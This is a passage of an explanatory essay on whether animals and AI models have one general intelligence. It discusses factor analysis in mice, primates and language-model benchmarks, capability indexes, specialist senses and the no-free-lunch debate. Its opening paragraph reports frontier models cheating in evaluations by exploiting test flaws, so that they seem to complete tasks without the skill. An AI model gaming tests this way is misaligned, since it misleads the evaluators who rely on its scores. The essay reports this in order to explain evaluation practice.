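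High scores can mislead too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test, and an evaluator who looks only at the final result would credit it with a skill it did not use. The evaluator has to go through the record of what the model did, as Terrace did with the recordings of Nim.

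## Is there one general ability across animals, and across AI models?

The ape comparison assumes that humans have more of some ability than apes do, and that AI will have more of it than humans. If minds consisted only of skills that varied independently, a chimpanzee could beat a dog at one task and lose at another, but neither would be more able overall. Psychologists look for a general ability by checking whether those who do well on one test also tend to do well on others.

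### Finding a general factor

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different tests tend to rise and fall together. A *general factor* is a statistical summary of this tendency. To calculate it, a researcher gives n tests to many individuals and rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely scores spread, so the n tests together have a total variance of n. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first factor. (Statisticians call the result of this particular calculation a principal component, but animal researchers use it for the same purpose.)

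If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best choice is to weight all the tests equally. The plain sum of n scores has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 and each of the n(n − 1) pairings of one test with another contributes r. Dividing by n, to keep to the rule about weights, leaves 1 + (n − 1)r. As a share of the total variance this is:

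share of variance = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For six tests, the shares are:

r = 0: 1 / 6 ≈ 17%

r = 0.1: 1.5 / 6 = 25%

r = 0.3: 2.5 / 6 ≈ 42%

Six unrelated tests therefore produce a first factor that explains 17% of the variance, and three produce one that explains 33%. In a small sample, chance correlations raise these figures. One safeguard is *parallel analysis*, in which researchers generate random scores for the same number of subjects and tests, and count the real factor only if it explains more variance than the random ones.

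In people, the first factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in cognitive test scores, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the animal evidence published with replies from its critics. The human result is among the most replicated in psychology, and the factor predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do.

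A general factor, however large, need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed this out in 1916. Suppose that vision, memory and attention are unrelated abilities, and that each of three tests needs a different pair of them. Any two tests share one ability, so all the tests correlate, at 0.5 if the abilities matter equally. By the formula, the first factor then accounts for 67% of the variance, although no ability contributes to all three tests.

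### Individuals and species

Researchers write g for a general factor among individuals of one species. They write G for a general factor among species, which they usually calculate from each species' typical performance. A species can have a g without there being any G, as these invented scores show:

| | Memory test | Detour test |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, healthy animal | 80 | 50 |
| Species A, sickly animal | 60 | 30 |
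| Species B, healthy animal | 50 | 80 |
| Species B, sickly animal | 30 | 60 |

In both species the healthy animal outscores the sickly one on both tests, so each species has a g. But species A averages 70 for memory and 40 for detours, while species B averages 40 and 70, so neither is ahead overall. Conversely, if every member of one species outscored every member of another on both tests, there would be a strong G across species, even if the differences within each species were random.

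In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect g in almost every animal species, whether or not it has anything like general intelligence. Harmful mutations tend to damage several abilities at once, so an animal that carries more of them will do a little worse at everything. They say this cannot explain G, which might instead come from differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres. They also warn against ranking species too readily, because the abilities that make an elephant smart would not serve a bat well.

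The ape comparison is across species, so it depends on G, but evidence of g still helps with interpreting G. Banerjee and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, point out that test scores might correlate across species because the tests rely on shared mental mechanisms or because of some spurious association. If the same mechanisms are at work within a species, its members' scores should show a similar pattern. The researchers gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and found a general factor with no separate clusters of abilities beneath it.

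### Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees

Most of the evidence for g in animals comes from laboratory mice. In the standard set of tests, a mouse learns to fear a signal, to avoid a shock, to tell odours apart, to run a maze and to find a platform hidden under water. The studies that Burkart and colleagues review include these:

| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 learning tasks | First factor 38% |
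| 241 mice | 5 learning tasks, with 2 more for some mice | First factor 38%, plus a separate spatial factor |
| 60 mice | 6 tasks and 3 control measures | First factor 19%; no general factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 tasks | First factor 48% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 tasks | First factor 34% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 tasks | Two factors; no general factor |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks | General factor, about 53% heritable |

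By the formula, a 38% share from five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.22. The mouse study that found no general factor included measures of activity and stress in the calculation. Adding measures that have little to do with learning lowers the share, and in a later experiment by the same group, a general factor appeared only when the researchers left them out.

Studies of mice also provide the best answer to Euan Macphail's worry that differences in scores reflect appetite, senses or fear. One team tested 43 mice on learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance, grip and reactions to stress. General activity, physical condition and direct measures of fear did not explain g. Mice that explored more scored higher, but mice given an anxiety-reducing drug explored more without learning any better. Training that challenged working memory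 raised g, largely by improving attention. In another study, of 26 mice, those with a higher g were also better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. These results suggest that g in mice is mental, though it applies to differences among mice, not between mice and other animals.

The chimpanzee studies disagree about whether there is a general factor, although they used almost the same tests. Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks about space, quantities, causes and the behaviour of others. In 2010 they analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 of the tasks. The chimpanzees' scores fell into a spatial group and a mixed group, and the children's into spatial, physical and social groups. Neither species showed a single general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks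 to 99 chimpanzees in 2014 and found one. The factor passed a parallel analysis and appeared again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Herrmann's team decided in advance which tasks belonged together, whereas Hopkins's team grouped them based on the scores. Researchers can also *rotate* factors, which means redistributing the variance among them so that each task belongs as clearly as possible to one group. Rotation makes groups easier to see but tends to hide a general factor. Hopkins's data showed a general factor before rotation and seemed to lack one afterward. Herrmann's result is also hard to treat as evidence that chimpanzees lack g, because the same method found no g in human children. But Hopkins's factor left much of the variation in performance unexplained. Its correlation with individual tasks ranged from about 0.05,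 which is almost nothing, to about 0.61.

In *Self control in chimpanzees relates to general intelligence*, Beran and Hopkins (2018) gave 40 chimpanzees the battery and a separate task that measured how long they would wait for a larger reward. They found a link between self-control and the general factor. None of the battery's tasks measures self-control directly, so this link is better evidence of a general ability than another correlation between similar puzzles would be.

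*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier and colleagues, 2020) pooled 555 correlations between mental abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). It concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. Squaring 0.185 gives 0.034, so an animal's score on one test typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in its score on another.

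Yet by the formula, that same correlation of 0.185 gives a first factor that explains 35% of the variance for five tests, or 32% for six. Researchers report roughly these figures for mice as robust evidence of g. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how impressive the data are. The correlation is consistent enough to take seriously, but it is too small to predict much about an individual animal.

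The true correlation could be larger, because noisy tests weaken the observed one. Spearman showed that the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variance in scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. But other influences inflate the observed correlation, since a bold or hungry animal may do better on every test that offers food. Poirier and colleagues also argue that factor analysis can produce spurious results when applied incorrectly. They recommend examining the correlations between tests directly. In one reanalysis, doing so revealed genetic links between abilities that summarizing the data by factors would have hidden.

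Another doubt is whether the tests measure general ability or only how quickly an animal learns simple associations. An animal learns to tell colours apart and to find a hidden reward in the same way, by trying things and remembering what worked, so a fast learner of associations will do well at both, though the tasks seem different. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of a wild bird, raises this problem for the whole field, in which first factors usually account for 30% to 60% of the variance. Results from other species are still accumulating. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) add pigeons, whose learning psychologists have studied for decades, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Aellen and colleagues (2022) found no general factor in cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, but Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre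 and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed the data and challenged that result in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*

### Ranking primate species

The correlations are much stronger between species. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published laboratory experiments of nine kinds on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, from lemurs and their relatives to great apes. In some, an animal had to reach around an obstacle, choose which of several crossed strings led to food, or use a tool. In another, called reversal learning, an animal learned which of two objects hid a reward, and then the experimenter switched the reward to the other object. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes outperformed every other genus. The factor also correlated strongly with brain size.

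Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) studied behaviour outside such experiments. They searched the literature for reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. After adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species, they found a first factor that accounted for 65% of the variance. With five measures, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between them, three times the figure that Poirier and colleagues found in their pooled data. The correlation is probably higher partly because a species' average is less noisy than one animal's score, and because lemurs and chimpanzees differ more than two chimpanzees do.

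The two rankings agreed, although one came from puzzles in captivity and the other from field reports. Burkart and colleagues also compared Deaner's factor with results from the self-control tests of MacLean and colleagues. Across 11 kinds of primate, the factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in self-control, after a correction for how closely the species were related. If each species had its own set of specialist abilities, we would have little reason to expect three different kinds of evidence to produce similar rankings.

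Studies that mix individuals and species give less support for a general factor. Herrmann and Josep Call tested 23 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans on eight kinds of task and found no general factor, although some individuals did consistently well. Federica Amici and colleagues reanalysed 17 tasks given to 99 animals of seven primate species and also found none. Burkart and colleagues reply that the number of species is what matters for finding G, so these are samples of four and seven. The species were also similar in general ability, so smaller differences in temperament and habit could hide a general pattern. For instance, chimpanzees and orangutans are keener than gorillas to pull things apart, which helps them with some puzzles and not others.

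That reply makes sense statistically, but it also limits what we can infer from G about close relatives, because G is clearest across a range of species as wide as lemurs to apes. Neither Deaner's nor Reader's ranking includes humans, so neither measures the gap in step 1 of the ape comparison. When Herrmann and colleagues first reported their battery in 2007, chimpanzees and children of about two and a half performed equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, and the children did better only on the social tasks. An adult would outdo a chimpanzee at far more than that, but the adult has also had years of teaching and has learned a language.

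In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues looked at the same gap another way. They found that children outscored chimpanzees by more on the tasks most closely tied to g, and inferred that g and G are probably the same thing. Burkart and colleagues accepted that this solved the puzzle of the mixed studies. The evidence is thin, because the link became almost perfect only after Woodley of Menie's team had dropped tasks one after another until three were left. With three points, unrelated numbers will produce a correlation above 0.95 about one time in ten, even without such selection.

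### Objections to a single scale

David Shuker and four colleagues, also replying to Burkart's team, list ways primates could show a strong G without any general intelligence. Leaf-eating monkeys tend to live in smaller groups, range over less ground and have little use for tools, so separate adaptations to each of these conditions would still correlate. Good depth vision and nimble hands help with many of the tests. Field reports may also be biased, because in the same amount of time an observer sees more tool use, deception and other behaviour in a large group than in a small one. Reader's team corrected for research effort but not for the number of animals in view.

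Burkart and colleagues answer that such flaws would mostly add noise, which would not correlate with brain size or self-control. This is persuasive for random error but less persuasive for differences in depth vision and hands, which could bias results in favor of larger-brained species. Shuker's group cites evidence that these traits evolved together with larger visual and motor areas of the brain, and so with larger brains overall. Group size is less of a problem for the laboratory tests, so the agreement between Deaner's ranking and Reader's is more valuable than either ranking alone.

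Juliane Bräuer and colleagues (2020) reject the search for a single animal cognition. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises their review of 40 years of research. They argue that psychologists take human thought as the standard and assume that abilities that go together in people must also do so in other animals. Their main cases are chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows, each of which is highly sophisticated in one area but poor in others that researchers usually expect to go with it. Following a pointing finger, using tools, cooperating and taking another's perspective could each evolve separately if a species' way of life favoured it. Bräuer and her colleagues also list tasks in which some animals outperform people, including navigation, waiting for a reward and statistical reasoning. They want researchers to study each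 species on problems that matter to it.

Three years earlier, Burkart and colleagues had answered a similar proposal from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who wanted to judge animals' intelligence by how well they adapt to their environments. They objected that growing thicker fur in autumn is also an adaptation but isn't considered intelligence. Testing animals only on problems they face in nature also makes it impossible to tell a flexible mind from a mechanism specialized for one task. A bird that remembers where it stored thousands of seeds may have a good memory in general or just for seeds, and researchers can find out which only by testing its memory for something it wouldn't need to remember in the wild.

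Bräuer's cases and Deaner's ranking are compatible. A correlation of 0.56 between abilities allows for many species that are excellent at one thing and poor at another, so anyone looking for three striking examples will find them. The cases do rule out the stricter view that a species' place in the ranking predicts its performance on every task. Similarly, in studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows, behavioural flexibility was not associated with innovation, problem-solving ability or brain size, although all of these are supposed to be signs of general intelligence.

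Amici, Call and Filippo Aureli take a position in between, suggesting that animals have several broad abilities, such as working memory and inference, that each help with many problems. Species could differ in each ability separately, so humans might exceed apes in all of them or in only some. Calling humans "more intelligent" would then be a reasonable summary of these differences without naming their cause.

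Step 1 of the ape comparison requires only a ranking, which an average over several broad abilities provides. Step 2 is the claim that the human advantage explains human control, and an average can explain that only if the abilities in it do. If one of those abilities mostly explains human control, step 3 has to be about that ability, which AI could lack even with a far higher average than humans.

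### The general factor among AI models

For AI, researchers test models instead of animals, and use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions, instead of boxes and mazes. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a first factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a first factor that accounted for nearly 80% among several dozen publicly available models. With eight benchmarks, a share of 80% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.77 between benchmarks. That is four times the average in Poirier's animal data, and higher than the figure for Reader's primate species.

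In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of factor analysis and found that three factors fit the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. They identified the factors as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text. As with the chimpanzees, the choice of method and tasks affects whether researchers find one factor or several. All three analyses used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their exact percentages may no longer hold.

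The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, covers current models. It merges many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparisons even between models that have never taken the same tests. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is:

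score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If a(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. The scale can keep extending upward because old benchmarks that every model now passes overlap with harder new ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied with Fable. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gap between the record and the previous high equals about four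 months of progress. The scores are unrelated to IQ, since the index's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

The index is good evidence that newer models are better than older ones at most of what benchmarks test. It cannot by itself show that models have one general ability, because the method assumes from the start that each model has a single capability. A model that is very good at mathematics but mediocre at reading images gets one number, as does a model that is fairly good at both.

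In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting a profile of abilities instead of a single score. They divide thinking into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give a model private tests that it cannot have seen in training, give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of adults the model outperforms. An average would hide the gap in a model that outperforms 99% of adults at reasoning but only 20% at learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

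They also report that existing benchmarks have large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). A general factor can summarise only the tests it is based on. If mice were given five maze tests, the results would produce a strong first factor, but it would measure navigation rather than general ability. The gap in learning is a particular problem for the ape comparison, because Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a mind can learn. A benchmark of exam questions mostly measures what a model knew when its training ended.

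### Shared training data and scale

Developers make a model more capable partly by increasing its *scale*, which means using more computing power to train it, usually with a larger network and more text. Different models also learn from largely the same text, much of it from the public internet. Scale and shared text could both produce a strong general factor even if the models had no general ability.

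AI models' scores on different subjects can correlate even if learning one subject doesn't help with another. Suppose that reading about chemistry improves a model only at chemistry, and reading about law improves it only at law. A large model trained on a hundred million pages of each will do better on both subjects than a small model trained on a million pages of each. Across many such models, chemistry and law scores will correlate almost perfectly.

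One way to look for this is to ask how much correlation remains among models of equal scale. The *partial correlation* between scores x and y, holding scale z constant, is:

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If chemistry and law scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.9 with scale, the correlation left after controlling for scale is (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. In this invented example, the apparent strong evidence of a general ability disappears. The real figures are less extreme. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between model size and the general factor, so size alone leaves most of the factor unexplained. But scale also includes the amount of text a model learned from, which can differ greatly between models of equal size. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that general capability rises predictably with training compute within a family of models, and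 that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

Many models on a public leaderboard are also not independent, because they are slightly modified copies of a few originals. A thousand of them may therefore provide little more evidence than a few dozen. Biologists face the same difficulty with related species, so Burkart and colleagues corrected for ancestry when they compared general ability with self-control. Companies can create another kind of correlation by preparing a model for every well-known benchmark, which raises all its scores together. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, note that developers can train models on material that resembles public benchmarks, after which a score may measure familiarity with the format.

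A defender of the ape comparison can accept most of this. G in primates may result from scale, if a larger brain improves many separate abilities at once. Arden and Zietsch offered this as a reason not to infer general intelligence from G. It can also support the comparison, because adding more of one resource would then improve performance on a wide range of tasks in both primates and AI models. The prediction that next year's models will score higher on most benchmarks than this year's depends little on whether they improve through one ability or through fifty that grow together.

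Whether a model has one general ability matters a great deal for predicting how it will do at tasks nobody has tested. If its skills come from one general ability, a high score on the index is a reason to expect competence at unfamiliar tasks, including whatever gave humans control over apes. If the skills are separate and merely grow together with scale, the score supports that expectation only for tasks that the training covered. The truth may be in between, with some skills transferring widely and others hardly at all.

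Experiments on training can settle whether there is one general ability, but correlations among finished models cannot. Burkart and colleagues recommend teaching an animal to solve a problem in one area and seeing whether it can apply the solution in another. A researcher can train two AI models in exactly the same way except that one gets no chemistry data, which is more control than anyone has when raising two chimpanzees. If the model trained on chemistry is also better at law, some of what it learned was general.

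## What specialist senses and skills show

A ranking of primates by general ability is compatible with some animals being outstanding at one thing, and some critics of the ape comparison start from such animals. Bats are better than humans at sonar and sharks are better at sensing electricity, so these critics argue that there is no single scale on which anything could be "smarter than humans". Most of them add that human intelligence is also specialized. If they are right, step 3 of the comparison, in which AI exceeds humans in a domain-general ability, may not describe anything real.

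### Sonar and the electric sense

An echolocating bat judges distance by timing the echo of its call. Sound travels about 343 metres a second and has to go out and back, so moving an object one centimetre farther away delays the echo by about 58 microseconds (millionths of a second). Luo, Macias and colleagues (2018), in *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision*, cite experiments in which big brown bats told two distances apart when the echo delays differed by 36 to 80 microseconds, or 6 to 14 millimetres of distance. In other tests, where the delay jumped back and forth from one call to the next, bats noticed jumps of less than a microsecond. In one case they noticed a jump of ten billionths of a second, equivalent to a target moving less than two thousandths of a millimetre.

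Single nerve cells are much less precise than that. In the relevant part of a bat's midbrain, the timing of even the best ones varies by 100 microseconds or more. Luo and colleagues recorded from seven awake bats and found that the combined signal of many cells firing together varied by as little as 17 microseconds. Timing errors partly cancel out in a group and shrink with the square root of the number of cells, so a hundred cells can be about ten times as precise as one.

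Some blind people also echolocate, by clicking their tongues. *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (Thaler, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) tested eight people who had done so daily for more than three years. On average, they noticed when a disk half a metre away moved by 3 centimetres, and when a disk one and a half metres away moved by 7. The big brown bat does two to five times better than the 3-centimetre figure, but other bats do less well. *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats* reports that bats in several studies could detect differences in echo delay of 36 to 176 microseconds, and that the figure for one species was about 250, which corresponds to more than 4 centimetres. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough. A practised human may be about as good at judging distance as some bats, but bats are far better at the finest timing.

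Humans have nothing like a shark's electric sense. *Navigation by Induction-Based Magnetoreception in Elasmobranch Fishes* reports that hammerhead sharks typically respond to fields of 2.5 microvolts per metre, and that the weakest field to which one responded was about 0.05 microvolts per metre. Spreading the voltage of a 1.5-volt battery evenly over 600 kilometres would produce a field of 2.5 microvolts per metre.

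### From the octopus to AI

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. He described an octopus's intelligence as "specialized in the problem of being an octopus", and a human's as specialized in being human. He also doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor would learn to use its limbs or survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky quotes both passages in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

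Chollet takes a more careful position in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, so tests of fitness would produce a general factor. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can still climb Everest, but they are useless on Venus or in the deep ocean. Chollet thinks human minds are similar, broad for something that evolved to solve a few problems but narrow compared with all possible problems. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet suspects that they solve the first problem with brain systems that evolved for navigation.

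Kevin Kelly makes a more sweeping argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He challenges people who believe intelligence lies on a single scale to rank eight very different animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He says a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns but has other abilities that are much weaker than ours. Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, so specialists will always outperform a general-purpose mind. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. He expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind that excel in different directions.

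*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only for a human, since ordinary computers beat him easily. It also uses echolocation as an example. It suggests that people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

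The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept much of this but do not find it reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. There are too many possible goals and environments to count, and no natural way to weigh them against each other, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel see only arbitrary ways to reduce intelligence to one number. They expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and they worry that we could fail to recognise a highly intelligent system because it thinks in unfamiliar ways.

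Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom already grants that bats "interpret sonar signals better than man" and that calculators are better at arithmetic. He was concerned with machines general enough to replace humans in all areas. Bats' sonar therefore bears on his argument only if it shows that no animal or machine can have more general abilities than another.

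### Scores and weights

An example with invented scores out of 10 shows what specialists do to a ranking.

| | Echolocation | Electric sense | Memory for places | Learning new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Shark | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Human | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

To get an overall score, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. If all four count equally, the bat comes first with 4.75, followed by the human with 4.25 and the shark with 4. If learning gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the human comes first with 7.7, followed by the bat with 3.7 and the shark with 2.8. If the electric sense gets the 70%, the shark comes first with 7.6. Any of the three can therefore come first, and the scores alone don't show which weights to use.

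A ranking is safe from this objection only when one party scores at least as high as the other on every ability. That party's weighted total then cannot be lower, whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. If each party scores higher on some ability, a critic can reverse the order by putting enough weight on an ability where the lower-ranked party scores higher. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are correct that no complete ranking of minds exists.

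Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they need one. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a brother and sister. If he is better at composing and she is better at writing novels, nobody can say who is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, it starts to seem silly to call them equals. In the table's terms, if all the differences are the same size, he scores higher overall only if his one skill gets more than half of the total weight.

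Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that this depends on how one counts, since someone could divide novel-writing into a thousand skills or treat all two thousand of the sister's skills as one. This is a good objection to calling her more intelligent in some absolute sense, but it has less force when there is a specific question to answer, because the question determines how much each skill matters. If a company is choosing someone to write a novel, skill at composing is irrelevant. In the ape comparison, the relevant abilities are those that help one party gain control over another, and hearing the echo of a moth may not be one of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also treat generality as relative to the goals and environments of interest, and they accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

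### No free lunch

Chollet's 2017 essay and Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the mathematical *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. The theorems concern programs that learn from examples to make predictions about new cases. According to one of them, all such programs are equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems.

Three coin flips show why. Suppose a learner sees the first two flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, all equally likely under the theorem's assumptions. Each possible pair of first flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. A learner that always guesses heads is therefore right in four of the eight sequences, as is one that repeats the last flip or guesses its opposite, and no other method can do better.

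Chollet concluded in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. But the theorem is far too strong to support that conclusion. Averaged over all possible problems, humans and octopuses do no better than a coin toss. If this average were the measure of ability, octopuses would have no intelligence at all, not even specialized intelligence. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see it used to draw conclusions about the limits of AI.

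The weak point is the assumption that all problems are equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, it implies that tails is still as likely as heads on the next flip, because the two longer sequences count the same. Nobody could learn anything from experience in such a world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how far the real world is from this. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million heads has a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Among all strings of n binary digits, the share that a program at least k digits shorter than the string can produce is at most:

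2^(1 − k)

For k = 20, that is about one string in 524,000. Almost every possible dataset is therefore noise that nobody could compress even slightly, but real datasets usually compress well.

This common structure can help one learner with very different problems. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to label these images, although they looked nothing like photographs. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, now do many jobs that used to require separate kinds of program.

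In his 2019 paper, Chollet concedes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems. He still takes from the no free lunch theorem that a learner has to make assumptions about the world. That is true, but one such assumption, that the future will resemble the past in some simple way, is useful almost everywhere.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical argument that, with a fixed amount of energy or computing power, a system that concentrates on one task should beat one that divides its effort among many. They cite AlphaFold, a program built to predict protein shapes, and studies in which training a network on several tasks made it worse at some of them. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, so the size of the trade-off has to be found by experiment rather than derived from a theorem.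 The argument assumes equal resources. A general system with a thousand times a specialist's computing power could beat it at its own task, and a human body and brain use far more energy than a bat's.

### How one learner can be more general than another

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet uses a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. Someone who starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely, and then sees M heads and N tails, should use Laplace's rule of succession:

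chance of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule contains no information about any particular coin, but its estimate soon adapts to whichever coin is being flipped. Yudkowsky compares it with a specialist rule that always assumes a 73% chance of heads.

He also considers sequences with patterns. If the 150 heads and 75 tails came in the order heads, heads, tails, repeated 75 times, Laplace's rule would still give heads a probability of about 67%, while a person would notice the pattern and be almost sure of heads. The table shows how often each method would be right in the long run if we always guessed the side it gave the higher probability. It uses a program instead of a person because people also see patterns in noise. The program looks for repeating patterns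 and otherwise uses Laplace's rule.

| | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, heads, tails, repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes 73% heads | 73% | 7% | 67% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule plus a search for patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each method does at least as well as the one above it in every column, so no weighting of the columns can reverse the order. The specialist keeps only a small advantage, since it is right about the first coin from the first flip, while Laplace's rule needs about a dozen flips to get close. A critic could add a column for a sequence that sets up a pattern and then always breaks it, and the program that looks for patterns would come last in that column. Yudkowsky answers that we don't live in a world like that.

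Yudkowsky treats Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body in the same way. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the specialist rule, unable to learn to control a new body. Or it may be like Laplace's rule with a built-in bias, as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first estimate of the chance of heads would then be 73/100, the same as the specialist rule's. But after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would be down to 13%, and after ten thousand it would be below 8%. An innate bias of this kind would therefore slow learning without preventing it. He adds that people who had to control an octopus-like robot from a console would probably manage, as they do with cars and aeroplanes.

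This shows that "more general" can have a definite meaning in a world with regularities, but not that humans are more general than octopuses in the way Laplace's rule is more general than the specialist rule. That claim needs evidence about animals. Yudkowsky's evidence is that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. This is weak evidence about individual minds, because nobody could have got there without centuries of other people's knowledge.

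### LeCun and Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI had the same disagreement in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence is "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said humans are bad at chess because they cannot remember enough of the possible moves and replies to search through them. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as saying that many animals beat us at some tasks, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot imagine the problems we cannot think about.

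Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

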